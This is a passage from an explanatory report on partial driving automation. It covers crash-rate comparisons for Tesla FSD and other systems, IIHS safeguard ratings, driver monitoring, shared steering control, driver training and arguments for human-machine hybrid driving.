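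Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference over so many miles, but national averages are often a poor benchmark for such systems. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) gives several reasons, including driving environment, vehicle age and definitions of crash severity.

Road type is the easiest of these to check. In 2021, interstate highways carried 26% of the miles that Americans drove but had only 10% of the crashes, according to Cicchino. Per mile, other roads had about three times as many. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post by a critic of the company, takes from Tesla's own reports that 42% of FSD miles are now off highways, which leaves 58% on them. If those highways were as safe as interstates, an ordinary driver with the same mix would have:

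0.58 × (10 ÷ 26) + 0.42 × (90 ÷ 74) = 0.73 times the average crash rate

Road type alone would therefore make FSD look about 27% safer than average. That is a large bias, but it falls far short of explaining a claim of one-eighth.

The age of the cars should explain some of the rest. Teslas have AEB, which many cars on American roads lack, and newer cars tend to crash less overall. Tesla's drivers may also include fewer of the young people who crash most. Drivers also choose when to use the system and take over when it makes a mistake, so the figure measures the driver and the system together. Part of Tesla's advantage could still be real, but a comparison with the national average can't show how much.

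A much better test would compare Teslas with the automation on and off on the same kinds of road. Goodall (2024), whose work Cicchino describes, partly did this by adjusting Tesla's published crash rates for the share of driving on freeways. After the adjustment, the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. Leslie and colleagues point out that any such comparison is still difficult because drivers seem to choose lighter traffic for these systems, even on a single type of road.

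Critics make a similar mistake when they rely on crash counts. Tesla cars using driver assistance had a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report severe Level 2 crashes but not the miles driven with the system on. FSD subscriptions rose by about two-thirds in a year, so the count would probably have risen even if the system had become somewhat safer.

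Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than miles. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes with airbag deployment rose 186% from the year before to 414 off highways, and 160% to 536 on highways. If the mileage figures support the argument, that is reason for concern about how the system performs as people use it more widely. But a worsening crash rate doesn't necessarily mean the system is worse than a human driver, which is what the post's title suggests, because that comparison again depends on which humans and which roads.

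### How large the effect could be

Even a very good partial automation system for highways could prevent only a small share of all crashes. Cicchino found that 6% of police-reported American crashes in 2021 were of the kinds relevant to these systems and happened on interstates. If every car had partial automation and drivers used it for half of their interstate driving, it could affect about 3% of crashes at most. If it prevented a fifth of those, total crashes would fall by 0.6%. The United States has roughly 6.2 million police-reported crashes a year, so that would be about 37,000 fewer, but automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention would have stopped some of them anyway.

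The same arithmetic limits the harm these systems could do through the same types of crash. If partial automation made those crashes 20% more likely because drivers stopped watching, the total would rise by 0.6%. An effect of that size in either direction would be very hard to detect in national statistics, which is one reason a few well-investigated crashes can't settle the question.

Point-to-point systems could do much more good or harm, because they also work on streets with junctions, where far more crashes happen. The large independent studies provide little evidence about them. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), published in August, covers only models up to 2023, leaves out Tesla, and has no data on which systems drivers had switched on. It found that cars with lane centering and departure prevention were overrepresented in road-departure crashes among drivers aged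 65 and over, and on roads with complicated lane layouts. PARTS treats these findings as signs of where to look for weaknesses, not as estimates of effectiveness.

On highways, ACC and lane centering most likely have a small effect on crashes, which could be an increase or a decrease. AEB's benefit is large, and PARTS and UMTRI estimated it similarly, though their studies include some of the same GM vehicles. Outsiders can't reliably estimate the effect of point-to-point systems until carmakers release crash and mileage records that show when the system was on, what kind of road the car was on, and who was driving.

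## Which designs and training keep drivers engaged and skilled?

Careful driver monitoring, and lane centering that lets the driver steer too, can probably keep drivers more engaged. Half an hour of instruction teaches them a good deal about a system's limits. But researchers have mainly tested how these approaches affect attention and knowledge, which they can measure within weeks. No published study appears to show that any design, course or practice schedule preserves the driving skill of people who use partial automation for years.

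### Monitoring hands and eyes

Many cars monitor the driver by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. On a straight road, a driver who rests both hands on the wheel and watches the traffic may apply almost no torque and get a warning. Someone reading a phone can avoid the warning by nudging the wheel now and then. A camera pointed at the driver comes closer to measuring attention because it records where the head and eyes are directed. It also works when the driver's hands are off the wheel, so hands-free systems such as BlueCruise depend on it.

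Warnings change how drivers behave, partly for the worse. The month-long Tesla trial showed that drivers can learn to answer reminders faster while looking away from the road more. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that people trained to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that. Lockouts penalize drivers for ignoring warnings, but they deter only the inattention that the sensor detects.

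The rule for triggering a warning therefore matters. Ford's camera restarted its five-second timer whenever the driver glanced at the road, and the NTSB concluded that monitoring should evaluate glances over a longer period. If a car instead warned anyone who had looked away for six of the previous 20 seconds, a driver who looked away for 4.5 of every five seconds would get a warning after 6.5 seconds. Ford's system would never warn that driver. The stricter rule would also produce more needless warnings, for example when drivers checked their mirrors or looked for an exit.

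### Why eyes on the road are not enough

A driver can look straight at a stopped lorry and wait, assuming that the car will brake for it. Better camera monitoring cannot correct that assumption, because the driver is already looking in the right place. In a 2018 experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, which de Winter and colleagues describe, people braked later in a takeover when the automation was fully reliable than when it was 50% reliable, perhaps because they assumed that it would handle the situation.

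Larsson and colleagues found in 2022 that holding the wheel helped drivers stay in their lane when they intervened, while keeping their minds on the road helped them respond faster. Cars can check a driver's hands and gaze, but they can't directly check what the driver is thinking about.

### What ratings and rules require

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards for partial automation. For a good rating, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hand position, give visual and audible warnings, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. Drivers must start or confirm every lane change, and lane centering must not discourage them from steering. The automation must also not work when the driver has disabled automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention.

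None of the 14 systems was rated good. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The table shows six of them.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Cooperative steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Good |
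| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Good |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving, 2023 software | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |

Ford's BlueCruise scored at least as high as any other system for driver monitoring in the IIHS ratings, yet both fatal BlueCruise crashes of early 2024 involved the model that IIHS rated.

The ratings also cover older software. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the Tesla versions came before a December 2023 recall, and some carmakers were already changing their systems. Harkey called the fixes "readily available" because at least one system did well in each category. That may be true, but the ratings assess design features, and IIHS has not shown that cars with better ratings crash less.

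The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In March 2026 the NTSB, which can only recommend rules, said the country urgently needed one. It noted that IIHS and Euro NCAP, a European consumer testing programme, already use stricter tests. CBT News reported that NHTSA, which can make such rules, promised to review the recommendations and had three BlueCruise investigations pending. The NTSB also concluded that both fatal crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise.

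AutoTechInsight's *Mobileye highlights key ADAS regulations shaping 2026* reports that the performance requirements the EU scheduled for July 2026 cover driver attention monitoring, among other features. GII Research, which sells market reports, says the EU also applies UN Regulation 171, an international rule on Level 2 systems, when it certifies cars.

China's mandatory standard for Level 2 systems takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers data recording, how the car communicates with the driver, user instructions and user training, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). Regulators will check systems through track tests, road trials and document reviews, as Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* explains. The draft standard drew on Regulation 171 but differed from it on driver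 monitoring and on when systems must switch off, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Carmakers may therefore need to change a system approved in Europe before they can sell it in China.

### Steering together

Monitoring checks on drivers who have stopped steering, while shared control gives them some steering to do. In haptic shared control, the driver feels the machine's contribution as a force on the wheel. The basic rule is:

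assist torque = gain × (system's steering angle − driver's steering angle)

The system's angle is the steering angle its software calculates for the road ahead, and the driver's angle is where the driver is holding the wheel. If the two are equal, the driver feels no push from the motor. The gain sets how hard the motor pushes for each degree of difference between them.

Suppose a bend needs 10 degrees of steering and the driver is holding the wheel at 6. With an illustrative gain of 0.1 newton metres (N·m) per degree of error, the motor adds 0.4 N·m, which the driver can easily ignore. With a gain of 1.5, it adds 6 N·m, which the driver would have to work to resist. At zero gain the driver is steering manually, and at a very high gain the machine is effectively steering alone.

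The gain also determines what happens when the driver lets go. The tyres pull the wheel back towards straight ahead, say by 0.2 N·m per degree, and it settles where that pull balances the software's push, at about 3 degrees with the low gain and 9 with the high one. With the low gain, the car runs wide until the software calculates a larger angle and pushes harder. That fits a 2012 simulator study by Mulder and colleagues, in which the car stayed on the road when drivers let go but strayed further from the center of the lane. Drivers who kept hold of the wheel did better than the software alone and better than when they steered without it.

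A high gain is annoying when the driver has a good reason to steer away from the center of the lane, for example to give a lorry more room. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) note in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that some lane centering resists so strongly that drivers complain of it "fighting" them. Some carmakers have responded with a gain that starts high and drops quickly as the driver keeps turning the wheel.

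Another kind of shared control mixes the two inputs in software. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the usual formula:

steering applied = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × machine's input

With λ at 0.7, the driver's input has a weight of 70% and the machine's 30%, so if the driver steers for 10 degrees and the machine calculates 4, the result is 8.2 degrees. This works only if software can steer the front wheels independently of the steering wheel. The driver may also have trouble telling what the machine is contributing, whereas with haptic control the driver can feel it.

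### Sharing control or trading it

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated shared control in front of students for about ten years before publishing their arguments. The alternative to shared control is traded control, in which driver and machine take turns, as when a driver switches adaptive cruise control (ACC) on and off.

Abbink thinks that as long as drivers are responsible for the automation's failures, they should share the steering with it. His best evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers sharing control stayed on the road, while everyone who had left the steering to the automation went off it. Having their hands on the wheel already helps drivers greatly when there is so little time before the car leaves its lane. Abbink would accept traded control, in which the driver and the automation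 take turns steering, once carmakers take responsibility for what happens while the automation is on.

De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that shared control preserves human error. He relies most on a 2020 simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues of emergency steering around a pedestrian. Suppose the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in 1%. From the study's results, he calculates the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies:

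- automation alone: 10
- shared control with high gain: 55
- shared control with low gain: 228

By his account, automation alone would still cause the fewest collisions if it steered the wrong way in a quarter of emergencies.

This is a good argument for letting a machine act alone in the last second before a crash, but a weaker one for letting it steer for the whole trip. The calculation covers only real emergencies, so it leaves out any swerves the machine makes when there is no pedestrian. It also assumes that the machine always does something. When the automation in the experiment did nothing, traded control led to more collisions than shared control. That failure matters most for a supervising driver. Abbink wanted to leave emergency systems out of the debate because drivers do not hand over any ordinary driving to them, but De Winter accused him of excluding an inconvenient counterexample.

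De Winter's other objections apply directly to everyday driving. Shared control improves steering only slightly. In one simulator study, drivers averaged 7.4 cm from the center of a narrow road with shared control and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could cancel the benefit. And drivers may not notice whether the system is on, because it applies almost no force when their steering matches its own.

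He also doubts that shared control preserves skill. Research on learning movements has found that physically guiding people doesn't help them learn and may hinder them. A driver whose steering wheel always turns slightly towards the right angle may stop learning to find it unaided. Abbink expects continuous steering to prevent de-skilling, but neither has long-term evidence from drivers.

Petermeijer accepts that drivers might stay involved through the steering wheel, but notes that there is little evidence for this and that someone could hold the wheel for hours while thinking about something else. In a test-track study he ran with colleagues, the car passed uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. With traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over. With shared control, which they preferred, they could correct the car's path and leave the automation on, though they had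 to push against the wheel.

He suggests choosing according to how much warning the car can give. If it can recognise its limits early, drivers have time to take over and trading control works well. If it may fail without notice, they should already be steering. By this criterion, most Level 2 driving calls for shared control. But Petermeijer expects that drivers would have to switch off even shared control in dense city traffic, so shared control is less helpful for point-to-point systems.

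### Owners whose lane centering stays on

Most lane centering systems on sale already stay on while the driver moves the car within its lane. In the IIHS ratings, 11 of the 14 systems got a good score for this feature, called cooperative steering. To find out whether it makes owners more willing to act, Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 regular users between August 2023 and March 2024, about 315 for each of four makers. The Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative, and the Tesla and GM systems were not.

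The owners watched three videos filmed from the driver's seat with the automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. After each video, the owners chose how they would steer and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

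With the weaving trailer, owners of cooperative systems (Ford and Nissan) were 29% more likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would steer to one side of the lane, and 48% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel. Few in either group said they would keep their hands off, about 5% of Ford and Nissan owners and 10% of Tesla and GM owners. On the clear road, the groups hardly differed in how they said they would use their hands.

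Mueller suggested in IIHS's summary that drivers may hesitate to steer if "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again". That is plausible, but most owners of all four makes, including Tesla and GM, believed that their lane centering stayed on when they steered. If having to reactivate it does discourage them from steering, it must have shaped their habits without their noticing why. Mueller and her colleagues do think the influence is largely implicit.

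A survey like this can't show that the design caused the difference, because owners chose their cars. People who like to steer may prefer a Ford or a Nissan for other reasons, and the makes also differ in their displays, advertising and warnings. The researchers adjusted for how often owners drove hands-free and how they would steer without automation, but they could adjust only for what they had asked about. Owners also watched a video at home and said what they would do, which may differ from what they do at 70 mph.

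Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that gives people the same car, randomly assigns half of them software that keeps lane centering on when they steer, and records how often they intervene over several months. The survey gives carmakers a reason to run that test, and cooperative steering seems a sensible default in the meantime. Owners who believed their lane centering stayed on or came back by itself were also more likely to say they liked how it responded.

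### Teaching drivers what the system can't do

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to teach people about ACC and a lane-keeping system. The 36 participants were middle-aged or older drivers who had never used either. Twelve read owner's manuals, 12 studied a short illustrated summary on a tablet, and 12 practised in a simulator. The simulator group faced eight situations that the systems handle badly, such as a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle, fog and a lane closed by traffic cones. Training took 30 minutes.

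Everyone took a quiz before the training, immediately after it, and again within about a week, after driving a real car for 30 to 40 minutes. The table shows the estimated gains over the first quiz, in percentage points.

| Training | True/false, straight after | True/false, after the drive | Multiple choice, straight after | Multiple choice, after the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual | 28 | 25 | 49 | 46 |
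| Illustrated summary | 18 | 21 | 67 | 60 |
| Simulator | 11 | 17 | 40 | 42 |

The researchers conclude that the summary worked best, but the evidence is thin. Its advantage over the manual on multiple-choice questions was barely significant right after training and no longer significant after the drive. On true/false questions, the people who read the manual gained the most. With 12 people in each group, the safest conclusion is that all three groups learned something, and even that is uncertain because the study had no untrained group to show how much people improve just by retaking the quiz.

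During the drive, people who had studied the summary switched on the lane-keeping system 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manual, and ACC 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as safer engagement, which it might be if these drivers were switching the systems off in unsuitable places and on again afterwards. But they might also have been keener to use the systems. The researchers did not measure how quickly or how well anyone took over, so the experiment can't show that training improves takeovers.

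Earlier studies give more reason for caution. Noble and colleagues (2019) compared manuals with multimedia lessons and found virtually no change in how people drove. Beggiato and colleagues (2015) followed drivers as they learned to use ACC and found that they tended to forget limitations they never encountered. This is a serious problem for a single lesson at the dealership, because owners of better systems go longer without a reminder. Singer and colleagues (2024) found that training that stressed what a system could do made people overconfident, even though the information was accurate.

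Training might do more good if it covered driving skills as well as the car's automation. Horswill and colleagues (2013) found that even highly experienced drivers improved after a brief course in hazard perception. Drivers need that skill to supervise any system, and it remains useful when the software changes.

### Practising by hand

Bainbridge wanted plant operators to take manual control for a short time each shift, and aviation regulators now give similar advice. In 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines to "permit and encourage manual flight operations" when conditions allow, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. Studies have found that pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately, which supports this advice. But these studies are correlational, and in one of them the long-haul and short-haul pilots flew different aircraft.

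A 1958 laboratory experiment suggests that regular practice sessions could be short. Ammons and colleagues had people practise keeping a model plane level and on target while disturbances pushed it off. Those who came back after one or two years without practice were worse at first, but recovered in about 15 minutes. Steering is a similar task, so a driver who has lost some precision might regain it on one motorway trip. A driver who has to take over suddenly doesn't have 15 minutes, so the practice would have to come beforehand.

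Drivers could practice manual steering on a schedule, leaving lane centering off for one trip a week or for the first ten minutes on the motorway. The car could enforce and record this practice. However, nobody appears to have tested whether such a schedule preserves drivers' skill. Owners who let the car do nearly all their driving would probably benefit most. Routine practice would do little for emergency braking and swerving, which people need to learn on a closed track or in a simulator.

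Licensing authorities could require the minimum training that Casner and Hutchins want. China's new standard includes requirements for user training, though it regulates carmakers rather than driving tests. Authorities could also require learners to pass the test without lane centering or ACC, and add a separate test for people who want to use them. Britain already has a similar rule for gearboxes, under which people who pass the test in an automatic may not drive a manual.

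These changes would probably help new drivers most. But a test taken at 18 is weak evidence of what someone can still do at 40, after years of supervising automation. Regulators would need periodic retests to find out, and most drivers would resent them.

### Help only in emergencies

The surest way to keep drivers practised is to let them drive and have the car intervene only when a crash is imminent. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works this way. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have kept a promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States.

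Drivers who have only emergency assistance get as much practice as they would in an older car, and they have little chance to become complacent. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) may not brake until a collision is less than a second away, and as Abbink points out, no driver holds the accelerator down and trusts AEB to keep the car safe. Warnings are more likely to change habits, as parking sensors did for some of the Australian drivers.

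On present evidence, this is also the safer choice. AEB prevents about half of crashes into the vehicle ahead. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, IIHS's head of vehicle research, said of ACC and lane centering, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology."

But with only emergency assistance, a driver four hours into a motorway journey still has to steer and keep a safe distance from the car ahead, which is the work people buy partial automation to avoid. Drivers who find that work exhausting or painful have good reason to want more help than automatic emergency braking (AEB) provides. For them, the best compromise on the market is probably cooperative lane centering with a camera that tracks repeated glances away from the road, provided they can still take over when the lane centering fails.

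## Why are human-machine hybrids argued to be easier than driverless cars?

A driverless car has to handle every situation it meets, however rare. A human-machine hybrid, in which a person and an automated system both contribute to driving one vehicle, can leave the rare cases to the person. Supporters therefore expect hybrids to be useful long before cars can safely drive alone. Their argument works well for systems that protect a person who is driving, but less well for systems that a person has to supervise, because people tend to stop watching as the system improves.

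### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most driving is routine, and machines can do it.
2. The remaining situations are individually rare, but there are a great many kinds of them.
3. People deal well with situations they have never met before.
4. A person and a machine can therefore drive well together long before the machine can safely drive alone.

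Gill Pratt, who led the Toyota Research Institute, made most of these points in a 2017 interview with Ackerman, *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*. Most miles are so easy that people can drive them while daydreaming, he said, but a few are very hard. Machines are good at staying vigilant, while people are better at hard situations where they have to guess what someone else will do.

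Rare situations are a problem for driverless cars because there are so many kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and a car meets each one every 10 million miles on average. The car will then meet a rare situation about every 10,000 miles. If engineers solve 900 kinds, it will still meet an unsolved one about every 100,000 miles, and the engineers may never have seen the remaining 100 kinds. A person at the wheel could handle many of them without anyone having anticipated them.

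People's skill at handling novel situations is weak support for the conclusion that hybrids are easier than driverless cars. People handle such situations well when they are already driving, but a supervising driver may have only two seconds to respond after an hour of watching the car drive itself.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

The makers of a driverless car also have to show that it is safe, which may take longer than making it safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far test cars would have to drive. The simplest case is a fleet that never kills anyone:

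chance of no deaths = e^(−death rate × miles driven)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, the chance of driving 275 million miles without a death is 5%. A fleet that drives that far without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. The table gives the miles needed for this and for two harder tests.

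| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to reach the first figure in the table and 500 years to reach 11 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. In the invented example above, a fleet with that mileage would have only a 12% chance of having encountered any particular kind of odd situation.

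Testing is more feasible than these numbers make it seem. Ten thousand cars would cover 11 billion miles in about five years instead of 500. Bigger improvements also take fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, a fleet that halved the death rate would need roughly 1.1 billion miles. And a company can learn a good deal from injuries and crashes long before it has enough miles to compare deaths.

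Kalra and Paddock point out that the same statistics apply to any level of automation, given a suitable human benchmark. To show that a supervised system causes 20% fewer deaths than manual driving, a carmaker needs as many miles of driving as it would for a driverless car. But it can sell the supervised system first and let customers drive those miles. Tesla's customers have driven more than 10 billion miles with its driver assistance, yet the company's safety claims are still disputed.

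### Lessons from submersibles, spacecraft and airliners

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT who has also built underwater robots, thinks full automation has been "a loser of an approach" in other fields, according to *Robots and us*, an MIT News article on his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. Engineers in those fields kept promising machines that would work alone, he argues, but the best machines still had a person somewhere in the system.

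In a talk at Google that year, transcribed by VoiceTube, he said the Apollo computer's engineers first imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. Astronauts ended up with a rich set of controls. When Neil Armstrong took over to avoid a crater on the first landing, he left the computer on, contrary to legend, and moved to a less automated mode. He controlled the spacecraft's attitude with one hand and its rate of descent with the other, while the computer carried out his commands.

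The engineer James Kinsey hoped to build underwater vehicles that would follow faint chemical traces to hot springs on the sea floor. He came to think he was giving them too much autonomy. Their software depended on assumptions that might not hold in a new place, and when a vehicle wandered off, the people on the ship couldn't tell whether it had broken down or was following its program.

Some airlines have moved away from automatic landing systems. They prefer displays that project guidance onto the pilot's view of the runway, so that the pilot lands by hand and follows the same procedure in any weather. A hybrid like this can preserve skill because the pilot gets the computer's help while still practicing the landing.

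Mindell calls the best arrangement the "perfect five", on a scale from 1 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automatic). A person stays in control and can turn the automation up or down to suit the situation. He predicted that driverless cars would not be the most successful kind, and Waymo's driverless taxis have since tested that prediction.

His cases show that a machine can be more useful with people involved, but those people had advantages that drivers lack. The control room for Jason, a remotely operated underwater robot, held a pilot, an engineer and a navigator, and often 10 or 20 other people. Astronauts and airline pilots train for years. Exploration also has open-ended aims, so someone has to keep deciding what is worth looking at, whereas a car usually has a destination. A list of successful hybrids also leaves out machines that now run without operators, such as lifts.

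Mindell recognizes that handing over control is difficult. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the plane. Mindell thinks the computer could have kept the plane steady for quite a while without those sensors, giving the crew time to work out what was wrong. This remedy would be hard to apply to cars, because the car would have to drive safely through the situation it couldn't handle. He would also let drivers text, though not sleep. Drivers can't supervise while texting, so the car he describes would need to do more than today's partial automation.

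In 2017, he told MIT News that the strongest chess players were often combinations of human and machine. The comparison is less convincing now because chess programs are so strong that a human partner can add very little. A hybrid is better than a machine alone only while the person contributes something the machine lacks.

### High automation with high human control

A drawback of scales like Mindell's is that more automation seems to mean less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that this trade-off is unnecessary and that SAE was wrong to build it into its levels. He plots automation and human control on separate axes and thinks designers should often aim for a lot of both. A surgical robot, for example, makes finer movements possible while the surgeon controls the cut.

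Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, doesn't want this combination everywhere. Airbags and anti-lock brakes have to act too fast for a person to be involved, so they should work on their own. He wants little automation in activities like riding a bicycle or playing the piano, which people do partly for the pleasure of mastering them. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and treats too much automation and too much human control as separate risks.

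Shneiderman's example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers left an automatic control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control can be just as deadly, as when a drunk person can start a car and drive. He suggests a lock that keeps the engine off until the driver passes a breath test.

High automation and high control can coexist, but it is harder to say whether a particular car has both. A Level 2 car appears to, because the driver is allowed to overrule it at any time. But a driver who is looking at a phone can't do so before the car reaches a stopped lorry. Because control is of little use unless the driver can exercise it in time, Level 2 cars offer less of it than they seem to.

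Shneiderman appears to agree, since he cites a fatal 2016 Tesla crash as an example of excessive automation. But he thinks cars will gradually need less driver control, while regional centers supervise thousands of vehicles much as air traffic controllers supervise planes.

### A car that monitors its driver

In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Fridman (2018) considers driving very difficult and thinks people are great at it, which is a reason to keep them involved. He wants engineers to solve "the human-robot interaction problem perfectly and the perception-control problem imperfectly".

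The argument rests on a list of 15 technologies and how good each has to be. For a driverless car, the 11 that deal with the road and the vehicle, such as mapping, perception and planning, must be "exceptional", meaning that they also handle the rarest 1% of cases. If a person shares the driving, those 11 only need to be good, but the other four have to be exceptional: monitoring the driver, communicating with the driver, collaborating with the driver, and adapting to that particular driver.

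Fridman and his colleagues at MIT built a prototype with cameras that recorded where the driver was looking and software that estimated the driver's activity and mental load 30 times a second. The software combined this information with what it detected outside the car into a single estimate of risk, which rose if the driver kept glancing at a phone or a pedestrian was nearby. A screen showed the driver what the software had detected and how certain it was. A second neural network also calculated how to steer, and disagreement between the two systems was a reason to involve the driver.

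Drivers of partially automated cars can't tell what the sensors have missed, and this design addresses that weakness. De Winter and colleagues also give some grounds for optimism, citing experiments in which automation made drivers more aware of their surroundings. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive.

But Fridman's list is his judgement of what engineers need to achieve, and his paper reports no takeover times or crash rates. The plan also replaces one very hard problem with another, since cameras can't detect what a driver expects the car to do. The second neural network raises no alarm if both systems make the same mistake.

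### A machine that guards the driver

Toyota's version reverses the roles. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt Delivers Keynote at 2016 GPU Technology Conference* (2016), Pratt compared three ways for a person and a machine to work together. A parent teaching a child golf can tell the child where to hit the ball, which is like giving instructions to a chauffeur. The parent and child can also both hold the club and swing together, which he called parallel autonomy. In the third arrangement, two people take turns, like a pilot and co-pilot, which is how partial automation works.

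Pratt wanted to apply parallel autonomy to cars in a system called Guardian, in which the person drives all the time and the machine steps in briefly when a crash is imminent. Because the person is always driving, the car never has to hand control back to them. Anti-lock brakes are an early example of this approach. Pratt expected Guardian to intervene far less than 1% of the time with a normal driver.

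He also described an experiment with a paralysed woman who controlled a robotic arm through a brain implant. She couldn't put a cube in a box on her own. When software inferred what she was trying to do and added small forces to the arm, she succeeded every time, and she couldn't tell when the help was on. A driver who can't tell when the machine is helping may not realise how much they depend on it.

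By 2019, Toyota was comparing Guardian to a modern fighter jet, in which the pilot moves the stick and a computer keeps the plane within safe limits. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), Pratt said the driver would feel fully in control most of the time, with the machine nudging the car back as it neared the limits of safety. Toyota acknowledged that this is much harder in a car than in a jet, because a car must constantly detect and react to pedestrians and other vehicles (Digital Trends, 2019).

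Alongside Guardian, Toyota was developing a driverless car called Chauffeur. Pratt said in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017) that the two used basically the same perception and planning software. Guardian's advantage is that a person is still driving when the software fails. If Guardian misses a stopped lorry, the driver is no worse off than in an ordinary car, whereas Chauffeur would hit the lorry.

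Pratt therefore proposed "do no harm" as the standard for Guardian and near-perfection for Chauffeur. He estimated that the world's Toyotas drive about a trillion miles a year. If all of them drove themselves and made one deadly error every billion miles, they would make 1,000 such errors a year.

Doing no harm is still a demanding standard, because a machine that can take control of a car can also cause crashes. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock. If Guardian prevented half of these but also intervened needlessly once every 10,000 miles, and one in 100 of those needless interventions caused a crash, it would prevent 95 crashes and cause 100. It can avoid many of the crashes it would cause by acting only when a crash is nearly certain, though it will then prevent fewer.

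Guardian also does nothing for people who can't drive, which is why Pratt wanted Chauffeur as well.

### What happens as the automation improves

When a person supervises the machine, their combined safety depends on both of them:

errors that get through = errors the system makes × share of those errors the driver misses

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* uses this product to describe test cars with safety drivers. It warns that supervising can get harder as the automation improves, because people respond less well to rarer failures.

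Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of these errors, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. Engineers improve the system until it makes one error every 10,000 miles, but the driver now watches less closely and catches 90%. The car is no safer, because one error still gets through every 100,000 miles.

| System makes one error every | Driver catches | Errors that get through per million miles |
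|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 99% | 10 |
| 10,000 miles | 99% | 1 |
| 10,000 miles | 90% | 10 |
| 10,000 miles | 80% | 20 |
| 100,000 miles | 50% | 5 |
| 200,000 miles | 0% | 5 |

The better system would let only one error through per million miles if the driver missed 1% of errors however often they happened and whatever caused them. But human and machine failures may not be independent. Drivers relax when a system has worked well for a long time, so they become more likely to miss an error. Some conditions, such as fog, also make hazards harder for both the driver and the cameras to detect.

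Fog alone can greatly increase the share of a system's errors that the driver misses. Suppose that 90% of the errors happen in clear weather, where the driver misses 1% of them, and 10% happen in fog, where the driver misses half. Overall, the driver misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9% of the errors, nearly six times the clear-weather rate. About 85% of the missed errors happen in fog.

A less watchful driver can't cancel out improvements in the system indefinitely. Someone who misses 1% of the system's errors at first can at worst miss all of them, which is 100 times as many. Once the system makes errors less than one-hundredth as often, the car must be safer than at the start, even with the driver asleep. The danger is greatest in between, when the system works well enough that drivers stop watching but still makes errors they need to catch.

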